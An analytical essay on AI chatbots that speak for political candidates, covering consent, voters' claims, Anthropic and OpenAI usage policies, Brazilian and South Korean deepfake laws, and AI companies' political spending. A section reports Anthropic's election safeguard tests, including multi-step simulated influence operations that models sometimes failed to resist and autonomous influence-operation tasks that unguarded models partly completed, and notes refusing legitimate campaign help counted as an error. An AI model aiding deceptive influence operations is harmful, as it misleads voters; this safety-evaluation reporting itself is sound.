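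Volunteers are the closest comparison on scale. Civox, a London start-up, built an AI caller named Ashley for Shamaine Daniels, who was running for Congress in Pennsylvania. Ashley called for the campaign and did not imitate Daniels, which avoids the problem of a bot speaking as the candidate. Like a human volunteer, it talked to voters one at a time and out of the candidate's hearing. But volunteers make different mistakes, and each reaches a few dozen people, while one bad line in a bot's instructions can produce the same mistake in every conversation. On the other hand, the vendor can correct that line in a minute and can keep a transcript of everything the bot has said, which no campaign has for its volunteers.

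A defender of candidate chatbots could drop all three comparisons and say that people often consent to words they haven't seen. Someone who authorises a lawyer to negotiate for her may be bound by terms she never read. On this account, the candidate accepts responsibility for all of the chatbot's answers, including the bad ones, without approving each one.

I find this version more convincing, but it requires much more of the candidate than signing a vendor's form. If the bot tells a voter that she will oppose a bypass, she has to keep that promise or publicly correct it. Dean.Bot's makers instead posted a notice telling visitors to take its answers with a grain of salt, but a candidate who wants voters to rely on her bot can't also disown its mistakes.

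### What the notice does for voters

Visitors had to accept Dean.Bot's notice before talking to it, so the voter agreed as well as the candidate. The argument doesn't strictly need the voter's agreement, but someone who has read that a voice is artificial and clicked to continue can hardly complain about that later.

A voter who has been told she is talking to a bot might still complain that it misled her about the candidate. The notice corrects only the false belief that a human is speaking, and leaves her to find out for herself whether the answers match what the candidate thinks. A general warning that the bot may be wrong doesn't help much, since she won't know which answers to doubt. Such a warning can protect only voters who take it seriously, and they learn rather little from the bot, which weakens the claim that it educates voters.

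Labels also get lost. A voter who records thirty seconds of the bot and posts the clip may leave out the label, and the people who hear the clip have not agreed to anything. An audible reminder within the answers would help, though it would disrupt the conversation somewhat.

Wright's comparison with incognito bots is fair, since almost everyone would prefer a labelled bot to a hidden one. But it shows only that labelled bots are less worrying than hidden ones, and he didn't answer his own question of how bad labelled bots would be.

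### From a harmless bot to a rule for developers

The premise is that the campaigning is lawful and valuable. Dean.Bot was lawful at the federal level, and Daniels's case gives some support to the claim of value. The Nation reported that she was excited about the potential of Ashley, a bot that spoke over 20 languages, to reach more voters, understand them better and talk to them in more languages. It also acknowledged that AI callers could arguably help underdogs like her compete. Languages seem to me the best example. A little-known candidate may have no volunteer who speaks Vietnamese, so without the bot the campaign probably wouldn't talk to voters in that language.

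Scale is harder to count as a benefit. Civox's chief executive said in mid-December 2023 that the company planned to make tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of the year, and at least 100,000 a day soon afterwards. Even if campaigning is good for democracy in general, some of those additional calls may not benefit the people who answer them.

Banning candidate chatbots just because they are persuasive would also be inconsistent with what developers already allow. People can use their models to write a persuasive letter to a landlord, an employer or an airline, and few think the recipient has a grievance merely because the letter was well suited to him. People who favour a ban do have answers, but they should explain what is special about elections, since persuasiveness alone isn't a sufficient reason.

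Even if all the premises hold and the chatbot is also truthful, it doesn't follow that a developer must sell to campaigns. A company may turn away harmless customers because checking them costs too much, or because it wants to stay out of politics. The argument that a developer should allow candidate chatbots because they wrong nobody needs a further premise, that a developer should forbid only uses that wrong somebody. A company with few competitors is under more pressure to accept that premise than a small one, because its refusal shuts a campaign out of more of the market.

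The argument does limit the reasons a developer can give for refusing. The developer has to tell an honest campaign that distinguishing it from dishonest ones is too much work, rather than that its bot is wrong. For the candidate's consent, at least, that isn't very plausible, because a developer could ask the campaign for written confirmation or require the bot to sit on the candidate's official website. In the Phillips case, one email to his campaign would probably have established whether he consented.

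### How Anthropic loosened its ban

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once refused candidate chatbots as firmly as OpenAI does. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September, barred businesses from using its products for political advocacy, lobbying or "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". The same policy already required businesses to tell people when they were talking to an AI system.

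Anthropic was clearer than OpenAI that a candidate's permission made no difference. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), published four weeks after Dean.Bot went offline, the company said it did not let candidates use Claude to build chatbots that can "pretend to be them". A candidate who builds a bot of herself has consented to it, so the ban explicitly covered authorised bots. Anthropic's stated reason was that generative AI was relatively new and called for caution. Enforcement was fairly gentle. Anthropic said it warned violators, and suspended them only in extreme cases and after human review.

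The ban was broadest in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June. It now applied to every user and covered promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, as well as asking for votes or donations. A separate clause prohibited impersonation "without consent or legal right". The exception for consent did not help candidates, because the ban on campaigning still applied to bots they had authorised.

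Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a narrower rule that, from 15 September 2025, would prohibit uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved targeting voters. The company said it had thought a blanket ban appropriate given the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content to democratic processes. It said it still took those risks seriously, but that users had told it the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

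Anthropic dropped its blanket ban because the ban blocked too many honest uses, and its explanation didn't mention candidates who agree to a chatbot in their name. The company was moving towards the rule that the consent argument recommends, but for a different reason, so its change of mind is weak evidence for that argument's premises.

The 2025 wording also left even a careful vendor with a willing candidate unsure whether it could build a chatbot. One clause prohibited "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity". Campaigns solicit votes systematically, and the clause offered no test for when this threatens an election. Another prohibited personalised targeting based on "individual profiles or data". That clearly covered messages written from a file of voter records, but it was much less clear whether it covered a bot that learns in conversation that a voter is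 a nurse and then talks about hospital pay. Anthropic also gave "synthetic media of political figures" as an example of content designed to deceive voters, which could mean either that a cloned voice is forbidden only when it deceives or that every cloned voice counts as deceptive.

### The wording of November 2026

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* no longer contains any of those three phrases. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Anthropic now prohibits content, accounts and systems that "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of a real candidate", and gives officials, election authorities, campaigns and news outlets the same protection.

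The word "falsely" matters a great deal here. If a candidate's campaign commissions a bot and puts it on her website, the bot appears to come from her campaign, and it does, so on a plain reading Anthropic now permits it. This is an inference from the wording, because Anthropic does not seem to have announced that candidates may build chatbots of themselves or explained why it rewrote the clause. The rest of the policy supports the inference. It no longer contains a general ban on campaigning, and its introduction states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A vendor with money at stake would still be wise to ask Anthropic first.

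The authorised bot would also have to disclose that it is an AI, as Anthropic requires of every consumer-facing chatbot, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The notice need not name Claude or Anthropic, so a voter may never learn whose model the candidate's bot uses. Anthropic requires less disclosure about who is responsible for the bot. It prohibits customers from misrepresenting or intentionally concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, but it doesn't require them to name the sponsor. Dean.Bot's notice, which said only that "we" had made the bot, would have met the AI disclosure requirement, but it is unclear whether leaving out the super PAC's name was intentional concealment.

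A bot's individual answers could pose more of a problem under the rules than the bot itself, because a candidate who consents to a bot has not approved everything it says. Anthropic's examples of things that falsely appear to come from a candidate include "fabricated statements". An authorised bot that invents a position for the candidate has arguably produced a fabricated statement, even though she approved the bot and the page carries a notice. A separate clause prohibits false or misleading information about candidates and their policies. A bot could therefore comply with the rules when it launches and break them in a later conversation.

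When a customer uses Claude to give someone personal advice on law, medicine, investments or certain other subjects, Anthropic does require a qualified person to review the advice before it is delivered. Politics is not one of those subjects, so a bot may improvise its candidate's position on abortion without anyone checking it. If a voter asked the bot whether an old conviction stops him from voting, the answer would probably count as legal advice and need a qualified reviewer.

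### The four requests under Anthropic's rule

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have treated the speechwriter, the campaign, the unauthorised supporters and the consultant with the disguised text bot the same way, but it no longer does.

| Request | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Speech draft | Forbidden, as advocacy | Allowed | Allowed |
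| (b) Authorised, disclosed website bot | Forbidden | Allowed on a plain reading, while its answers are true | Forbidden |
| (c) Same bot from supporters, unauthorised | Forbidden | Forbidden if it seems to speak for her; probably allowed if the notice says she has not approved it | Forbidden |
| (d) Text bot that hides what it is | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In 2024 Anthropic's wording ruled out even the speech on housing, which OpenAI permits today. Anthropic has since become the more permissive of the two. The companies now disagree most clearly about the authorised website bot, and probably also about the speechwriter's forty emails for forty kinds of voter. OpenAI forbids those emails, but Anthropic has dropped its clause on voter targeting and seems to have no objection as long as they are honest. That may matter more in practice than the change on chatbots, since far more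 campaigns send emails than build bots.

The consent argument would not endorse how Anthropic's rules treat the supporters' bot. The bot's notice tells visitors that it is an AI system but not who is behind it, so many visitors would assume that it speaks for the candidate, and Anthropic would forbid it. If the supporters added a line saying that the bot is unofficial and that she has not approved it, it would no longer falsely appear to come from her. She may object as strongly as before, but Anthropic's clause on candidates would not prohibit the bot. The impersonation clause wouldn't either, because it covers only impersonation that misattributes content, misleads people about its origin or passes a machine off as human.

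Anthropic's policy no longer includes the phrase "without consent or legal right", and a candidate's consent now matters only because it makes true the claim that a chatbot speaks for her. Her remaining protection is the law. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to break the law, so a state law giving people control over copies of their voice would give her a veto that the company's clause on candidates does not.

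### What Anthropic's tests can detect

A company that permits honest campaigning needs to be able to recognise dishonest campaigning. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation. The other half were legitimate and included requests for campaign content, so refusing to help a campaign now counted as an error. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake.

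The models did less well in longer exchanges. Anthropic simulated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion through fake personas or fabricated content, in conversations that moved towards the goal step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The company adds monitoring once a model is in use, so the rate of successful abuse should be lower than the failure rate in these tests. These results are still more relevant to a deception rule than those from shorter exchanges, because somebody who wants a dishonest campaign bot is unlikely to ask for it in one sentence.

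Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A request for thousands of political messages is enough to reveal a violation of a campaign ban. The same request may be legitimate under a rule against deception, so safeguards would have to detect whether the messages are meant to deceive.

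Some of Anthropic's other election safeguards may not apply on a candidate's website. On Claude.ai, its own chat service, people who ask how to register or where to vote see a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Anthropic introduced the banner in 2024 because its models sometimes produced false information and were not trained often enough to cover the details of a particular election. A campaign that builds its own bot on Claude would have to add something similar itself.

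None of these tests addresses consent. The campaign's authorised bot and the supporters' unauthorised one could run on identical instructions and produce identical answers, so the model can't detect which one the candidate approved. Someone at Anthropic or the vendor would have to ask her.

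## The case that voters have claims the candidate cannot waive

A third view of candidate chatbots holds that the candidate's consent settles only her own complaint. When someone consents to being treated in a certain way, she waives her claim against that treatment, and it no longer wrongs her. But people can waive only their own claims. Although a candidate may let a developer use her name and voice, if voters have claims about how candidates may approach them, she can't waive those, just as a landlord can't agree on his tenants' behalf to do without heating.

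Under the consent argument, voters' only claim is not to be deceived, and a notice and truthful answers are enough to satisfy it. The voter-centred view adds several more claims. These need to be considered separately because a voter could waive some of them by clicking "accept", while others belong to people who never see the conversation.

### Judging the person

Voters elect a person who will spend years making decisions that no manifesto covers. They have reason to watch whether she admits ignorance, dodges or loses her temper when asked a question she didn't expect. A candidate chatbot gives them almost no evidence of this. Its composure comes from the language model and would be much the same if it were imitating her opponent. Even voters who know they are talking to a machine can come away thinking the candidate is quick and well informed.

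The consent side can reply that most voters never question a candidate in person. Anno could never have answered all of his avatar's questioners himself, so few of them lost a conversation with him. Rehearsed speeches and edited adverts also hide how a politician thinks. This reply works if the bot adds to the candidate's own appearances, but not if she skips debates and interviews and sends it in her place. Even then, a bot that described her positions in the third person would largely escape the objection.

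### Conversations that nobody else hears

Because a bot's conversations are private, it could tell a tenant that the candidate will cap rents and a landlord that she won't. Neither would have reason to complain, and nobody else would know. Other voters have an interest in campaign promises being open to challenge, and the two people who chatted with the bot can't waive that interest for them.

Defenders of the bot can point out that canvassers have always made promises on doorsteps, and that anyone can question a bot on a public website. Testing one is fairly easy. If the bot contradicts the candidate's published positions in a share *p* of conversations, then *n* independent test conversations will turn up at least one contradiction with probability

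1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a bot goes wrong in one conversation in a hundred, about 300 test conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A rival's staff could automate those tests and repeat them every week, which they could not do with canvassers.

But the calculation assumes that the bot treats the tester like any other voter. It doesn't hold if the bot texts only people on a chosen list or tailors its answers to a file on each voter. Outsiders could detect this from the campaign's transcripts, but they would need a right to see them, and publishing them would reveal what voters had said. So the reply mostly succeeds for a bot on an open website but mostly fails for targeted outreach.

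### What voters tell the bot

A voter who asks about the price of cancer drugs may mention her own diagnosis. A canvasser might note her name and how she is leaning, but a chatbot can store the whole exchange. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), an advocacy group, told Brazil's electoral court in a public consultation that protecting personal data is central to the integrity of information in elections.

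The consent side has a stronger case on voter data. The claim belongs to the voter in the conversation, and she can waive it if the campaign tells her what it will keep. Legislators can also protect her data without forbidding the bot. In Brazil, for example, the electoral courts publish the name of a campaign's data protection officer and a contact channel alongside the candidate's details, and duties are lighter for local races in places with fewer than 200,000 voters.

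The candidate's consent doesn't cover every voter her chatbot may affect. A campaign may learn from thousands of conversations which arguments work on nurses, for example, and then use those arguments on nurses who never spoke to the bot. Still, pollsters have long sold campaigns that kind of knowledge, so this is a weak reason to ban chatbots in particular.

### Who can afford more of it

Richer campaigns could buy more chatbot conversations, and voters have an interest in a contest that money doesn't decide. A voter who agrees to chat can't waive that interest for everyone else.

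But since so few of the people Convos texted in Wisconsin wrote back, a campaign's main difficulty may be finding people who will talk. Wealthy campaigns have the same advantage with post and television, and a spending limit would address all three. This argument adds little to the case unless chatbots turn out to win far more votes per dollar than other campaign methods.

### What voters themselves object to

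*Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports a representative survey and two experiments on American opinion, with 7,635 participants in all. It divides campaign uses of AI into campaign operations, voter outreach and deception. Participants viewed AI in campaigns mostly negatively and objected most strongly to deception.

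An authorised, labelled chatbot would fit best under outreach, so this result partly supports both sides. It suggests that a deception rule would address what bothers people most. But many of them also seem to dislike uses that deceive nobody, as the voter-centred view would predict. The categories are too broad to show whether someone who dislikes AI outreach minds the imitation, the privacy of the conversation or the money behind it. Disapproval alone also doesn't establish that voters have a claim, since plenty of them dislike attack adverts too.

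The experiments also give a reason not to rely on voters' disapproval to deter deception. Deceptive uses of AI increased support for halting AI development but did not substantially lower people's opinion of the party responsible. A campaign that deceives voters may therefore suffer little for it, while AI companies face some of the backlash.

### Brazil's ban on simulated conversation

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes detailed rules for campaign advertising, which the law calls electoral propaganda. Its *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) added two bans relevant to candidate chatbots.

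Under Article 9-B, a campaign may use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters if it prominently tells them that the content is artificial and which technology it used. But the article forbids "any simulation" of a conversation with the candidate or another real person. This ban has no exception for a candidate who agrees and doesn't depend on a copied face or voice, so on a plain reading it covers a text bot that answers as a consenting candidate. If a campaign breaks this rule, the internet company carrying the service can take it down, or a court can order the company to.

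Article 9-C forbids anyone to use deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy, "even with authorisation". The penalty can be the loss of a candidate's registration or, after the election, of the office. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. A fictitious person has no likeness to protect and cannot consent, so that part of the ban makes sense only as a protection for voters or rival candidates.

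The court kept both bans for the October 2026 elections and added to them. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids publishing new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. The reason given in an interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) is that labelling is not enough to neutralise the risk of manipulation so close to the vote. It is unclear how this rule applies to a chatbot, which composes something new with every answer but may not "publish" it.

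The 2026 resolution also bars companies that offer AI systems to the public from letting those systems recommend a vote or express an electoral preference, even when the user asks. A bot that asks for votes in its candidate's name might well break this rule too, although the text doesn't specify whether the vendor or the developer of the underlying model would be responsible. Judges may also shift the burden of proof when manipulation is technically hard to show, requiring the accused to explain how they used AI and prove that the content was lawful.

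The reported enforcement cases from 2026 involve videos and posts, and none involves a chatbot. On 8 May the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, over a post with altered images and voices of foreign public figures who seemed to support him. The judges described the deepfake ban as "objective", meaning that nobody had to prove the post could mislead voters. In July the regional electoral court in Alagoas ordered the removal of a post in which an AI-generated "grandmother of the backlands" urged people to vote for a politician known as JHC (Gullino, 2026, *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA*).

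The most prominent case began on 25 July at the Liberal Party's national convention, where the party showed an AI version of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio for president. The ban applied even if the person in the video had authorised it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Kassio reunirá ministros e pautará julgamento* (2026). But some of the judges thought the rule was hard to apply without a clear definition of a deepfake, according to Brígido's *TSE deve julgar na próxima semana se proíbe avatares feitos com IA* (2026).

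On 1 September the court ruled four to three that the video was not irregular. The majority reasoned that the party had used it only at the convention, before the official campaign, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026). The dissenters objected that the video stopped being lawful once it was streamed live on social media. The court also voted five to two to limit the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). That limit is hard to reconcile with the 2024 resolution, which extends both bans, where applicable, to political content outside the campaign period. Bolsonaro's permission did not decide the case either way.

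The court also defined a deepfake for future cases as synthetic content that creates or alters a person's image or voice and is realistic enough to confuse voters. Stylised avatars and caricatures don't count. This departs from the May judgment. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who wrote it, dissented, arguing that realism should not matter.

The disagreement comes from different views of what voters can object to. If they have a claim only against being fooled, an obvious cartoon doesn't violate it. If they have a claim to deal with the candidate herself, a cartoon that chats as her violates it as much as a perfect copy does. The September ruling moves the deepfake ban closer to protecting voters only from being fooled, although consent is still no defence. But the separate ban on simulated conversation, which matters most for candidate chatbots, contains no test of realism.

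### South Korea and "AI Yoon"

South Korea's ban followed an avatar that a candidate had approved. In the 2022 presidential election, the campaign of Yoon Suk-yeol, who won, presented a digital copy of him called AI Yoon. AFP reported at the time that Yoon had recorded hours of footage for it and that his campaign team wrote what it said. AI Yoon was closer to the Suarez bot than to Dean.Bot, since people approved its words before voters heard them. Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th* describes AI Yoon as a way to promote a "public-friendly image".

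In December 2023 a parliamentary committee approved an amendment to the election law. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* reported that the change would end this kind of campaigning. The article cited no major domestic case since AI Yoon that had caused alarm. Its examples of harm came from abroad, including a fabricated recording that circulated in Slovakia days before an election. So legislators banned a practice their own politicians had used openly, while the alarming cases were foreign and deceptive.

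The new Article 82-8 took effect in late January 2024. From 90 days before an election until election day, "no one" may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The ban therefore applies to the candidate, her supporters and anyone who shares a clip. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), which quotes the article, points out that neither the consent of the person imitated, nor a label, nor truth is a defence. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. Open Net is campaigning against the law, but the wording it quotes contains no exception for consent.

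Outside the 90 days, campaigns may use such material if they label it. Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* describes this as a compromise between legislators who at first disagreed about how much to allow. Like Brazil's 72-hour rule, the law treats a label as enough when there is time to correct a false impression, but not close to the vote. That is easier to defend than a claim that labels never work, though 90 days is a long time to allow for a correction.

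The two countries' rules affect chatbots quite differently. The table shows how the wording of each law applies to bots that the candidate has authorised and the campaign has labelled.

| Bot | Brazil, during the campaign | South Korea, in the last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, answers as the candidate | Forbidden, as simulated conversation | Outside the ban, which covers sounds, images and videos |
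| Realistic copy of her voice | Forbidden, as simulated conversation and as a deepfake | Forbidden |
| Obvious cartoon with an artificial voice, answers as her | Forbidden, as simulated conversation, though no longer a deepfake | Probably allowed |
| Text only, describes her positions in the third person | Allowed, with possible limits in the last 72 hours | Outside the ban |

South Korea's law thus protects voters from convincing audio and visual imitations but does not address most of the other voter-centred concerns. A text bot could hold private conversations with a million Koreans and record them all without breaking Article 82-8. Brazil's rule comes closer to the claim that voters should deal with the real person. But a Brazilian campaign could still run a labelled third-person assistant that talks to voters in private, so neither country has adopted the voter-centred view in full.

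Korean authorities have applied the law slowly. During the 2025 presidential race, police had yet to indict anyone under it, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*. The election commission filed its first complaint that May. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* says the accusations included 35 posts of images showing candidates in prison uniforms and ten videos with AI-generated newsreaders. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that two people were each fined 5 million won (about $3,400) in December. Before the June 2026 local elections, a candidate was reported to the police over a deepfake for the first time, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election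 Misinformation* (2026). The video contained false information meant to mislead voters.

Open Net asked the Constitutional Court in October 2025 to strike down Article 82-8. It argued that the law covers satire, accurate reconstructions of events, and members of minorities who campaign behind a virtual persona for their own safety. It also noted that, before the amendment, the election commission had said it could already act against deepfakes containing false facts under an existing offence. If so, Article 82-8 mainly adds power over deepfakes that contain no false facts, such as an authorised copy of a candidate reading out her real policies.

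Defenders of the law can answer that officials don't have time to prove falsehood in the last weeks of a campaign, and much the same argument supports a developer's ban. The commission has read the law strictly. In April 2025 it told internet companies, including makers of AI chatbots, that a video broke the law if there was any possibility that voters would misunderstand it, as Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reports. But officials still have to find the material to enforce even a simple rule. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* found that they were struggling in 2026 with clips shared in closed online spaces, and one-to-one conversations with a chatbot would be harder still for them to see.

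## The case that public law should decide, not the developer

In Brazil and South Korea, legislators and judges decided which AI imitations of a candidate campaigns may use. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have made most of that decision, and their answers differ. A fourth view objects more to companies making this decision than to either company's answer. It holds that a private company should not choose which lawful campaign tools exist, so a developer should follow election law and leave the rest to campaigns and voters.

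People who agree that public law should decide can still disagree about what the law should be. Someone who believes that candidate chatbots wrong voters could lobby for a ban like Brazil's, and someone who thinks they are harmless could lobby for a labeling requirement. In its mild form, the view is that legislators should write rules and developers should obey them. OpenAI presumably accepts this, since it supports two federal bills. In its demanding form, the view is that a developer may not refuse any campaign use that the law allows.

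### Rules that nobody voted for

From September 2023 to September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both forbade campaigns to build candidate chatbots on their models, although federal law did not. A campaign could look for another supplier, as Kennedy's did, but it had to do without two of the leading developers. Since Anthropic loosened its policy, a campaign that OpenAI turns away can now try Anthropic, but only as long as Anthropic keeps its present wording.

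Companies can also change their rules at awkward times, close to elections. OpenAI rewrote its campaigning clause on 10 January 2024, five days before the Iowa caucuses began the presidential primaries, and suspended Delphi nine days after the rewrite. In 2026 both companies introduced new policies within three weeks after the midterm elections. A legislature would have had to debate and vote on such changes, and a campaign that objected could have asked a court to review them. A vendor that objects to a usage policy can do little except ask the company to reconsider.

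Challengers with little money may lose most from a developer's ban, because it leaves the expensive ways of reaching voters untouched. In a 2026 Texas congressional primary, a single super PAC paid for nearly half of all the advertising on behalf of Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer, according to The Texas Tribune. OpenAI's rule doesn't affect television adverts like those, but it would stop Gober's rivals from answering them with a cheap chatbot built on the company's models.

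### Company money and executives' money in 2026

American Mission, the super PAC that backed Gober, belongs to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation of AI. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given money to its central nonprofit, Public First Action. So people and companies with a stake in AI law are trying to influence who writes it, and those companies also decide which tools candidates may use.

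Published totals often combine money from companies, their executives and their investors. For example, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from all three. The gifts most relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic break down as follows.

| Giver | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | $25 million | Leading the Future |
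| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, or its two founders | Reports differ | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | The company's | $40 million, in two gifts | Public First Action |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | His own | $1 million | A super PAC that favours AI regulation |

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million. But *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more. He had described the donation as personal, and OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views. Some OpenAI employees disliked the gift and announced that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) lists one AI company, Perplexity, among Leading the Future's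 main donors, but not OpenAI.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and announced another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the July gift "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", and a similar limit applies to the February gift. The restriction keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of candidate adverts, but it separates the company from the campaigns less than it seems to, because Public First Action also supports two committees that back candidates, and a gift for its policy work can free other donors' money for them. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei's $1 million went directly to a super PAC.

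The networks spent heavily, with mixed results. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races over the whole cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

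Leading the Future looks far more successful in CNBC's count from early July, when 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries. But those wins are little evidence of what the money achieved. Brian Roberts, a political scientist, told The Texas Tribune that the groups choose candidates who already agree with them, and they may well prefer likely winners too. In late October, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

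The argument from private power requires only a conflict of interest, whether or not the spending worked. Colin Allred's campaign for Congress in Dallas was nearly a test case. His website had a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that took the form of his six-month-old puppy and answered questions about his candidacy. By the time The Texas Tribune described it, a super PAC aligned with Public First Action had spent nearly $150,000 supporting him. Representative Julie Johnson, his opponent in the Democratic runoff, said the bot was spreading misinformation about Allred's record and endorsements.

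The puppy didn't speak as Allred, so it was not quite a candidate chatbot. But if Johnson had complained to Anthropic, the company would have had to rule on the bot of a candidate its political allies were helping. A decision for Allred would have looked like a favour, even if the bot's answers were accurate.

Nothing in these reports suggests that either company wrote or applied its rules to help a candidate, and the dates make that less likely. OpenAI banned campaigning years before Leading the Future existed, and Anthropic announced its looser rule in 2025, before its first gift to Public First Action. Still, people usually want a judge with a financial stake in a case to step aside, even without proof that the judge would rule unfairly.

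Handing the decision to Congress would not remove the companies' influence, however, because they lobby Congress. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1.02 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center mainly complains that industries that spend this way tend to get the laws they want. If that is right, a federal law on campaign chatbots might reflect the developers' preferences almost as much as their own policies do. The law would at least bind all developers equally, and opponents could read the bill and argue against it before it took effect.

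### Refusal, neutrality and delay

Developers can reply that refusing a customer is different from outlawing what he wants to do. A campaign that OpenAI turns away may still use another company's model, whereas a Brazilian campaign can't escape the electoral court's rule by changing supplier. This reply depends on there being other good suppliers, so it is stronger now than before Anthropic loosened its policy.

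They can also say that a ban on all campaigning is neutral. But it would no longer be neutral if OpenAI ever used its new power to exempt partners on a campaign, and people would reasonably ask which candidates its president had helped to fund.

The more serious difficulty is that law can be slow. Axios' *OpenAI endorses bill banning deceptive AI in election ads* (2024) reported that OpenAI endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in May 2024, just before a Senate committee was due to consider it. More than two years later, OpenAI was supporting a reintroduced version, S. 1213. That bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 31 March 2025, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows no later step. Unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

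But Congress is slower than most legislatures. North Dakota's convened in January 2025 and passed a labelling law with no votes against it, and the law was in force by August. An agency can move even faster by interpreting an old statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled on AI voices within three weeks of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

Legislative delay doesn't justify any particular company rule either. A developer needs some policy while legislators deliberate, but that policy could be to allow whatever the law allows. Candidate chatbots would then be governed by statutes written without them in mind, which might be worse than a cautious company policy. The mild form of the view is better here than the demanding one, because it lets a developer keep a temporary rule until a legislature acts.

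### Telephone companies

Supporters of the demanding form can point to phone companies, which US law treats as common carriers. A common carrier must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers, so a phone company can't refuse to connect a campaign's calls just to stay out of politics. If language models become as necessary to campaigning as phone lines once were, perhaps their developers should have the same duty.

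The comparison is weak in one important way, because a phone company carries words that the campaign chose, while a language model writes the words itself. If an authorised bot makes up a crime and accuses the candidate's opponent of it, the developer's product wrote the accusation, so the developer has a much better reason than a phone company to care how customers use its product.

Broadcasting is a somewhat closer precedent. US stations may not censor a candidate's own adverts, and in 1959 the Supreme Court held in *Farmers Educational and Cooperative Union v. WDAY* that stations therefore can't be liable for defamation in those adverts. A legislature that forced developers to serve campaigns would probably have to give developers similar protection, so a defamed opponent would have to sue the campaign instead. Developers could also plausibly object on free-speech grounds, since the state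 would be requiring their models to write political messages.

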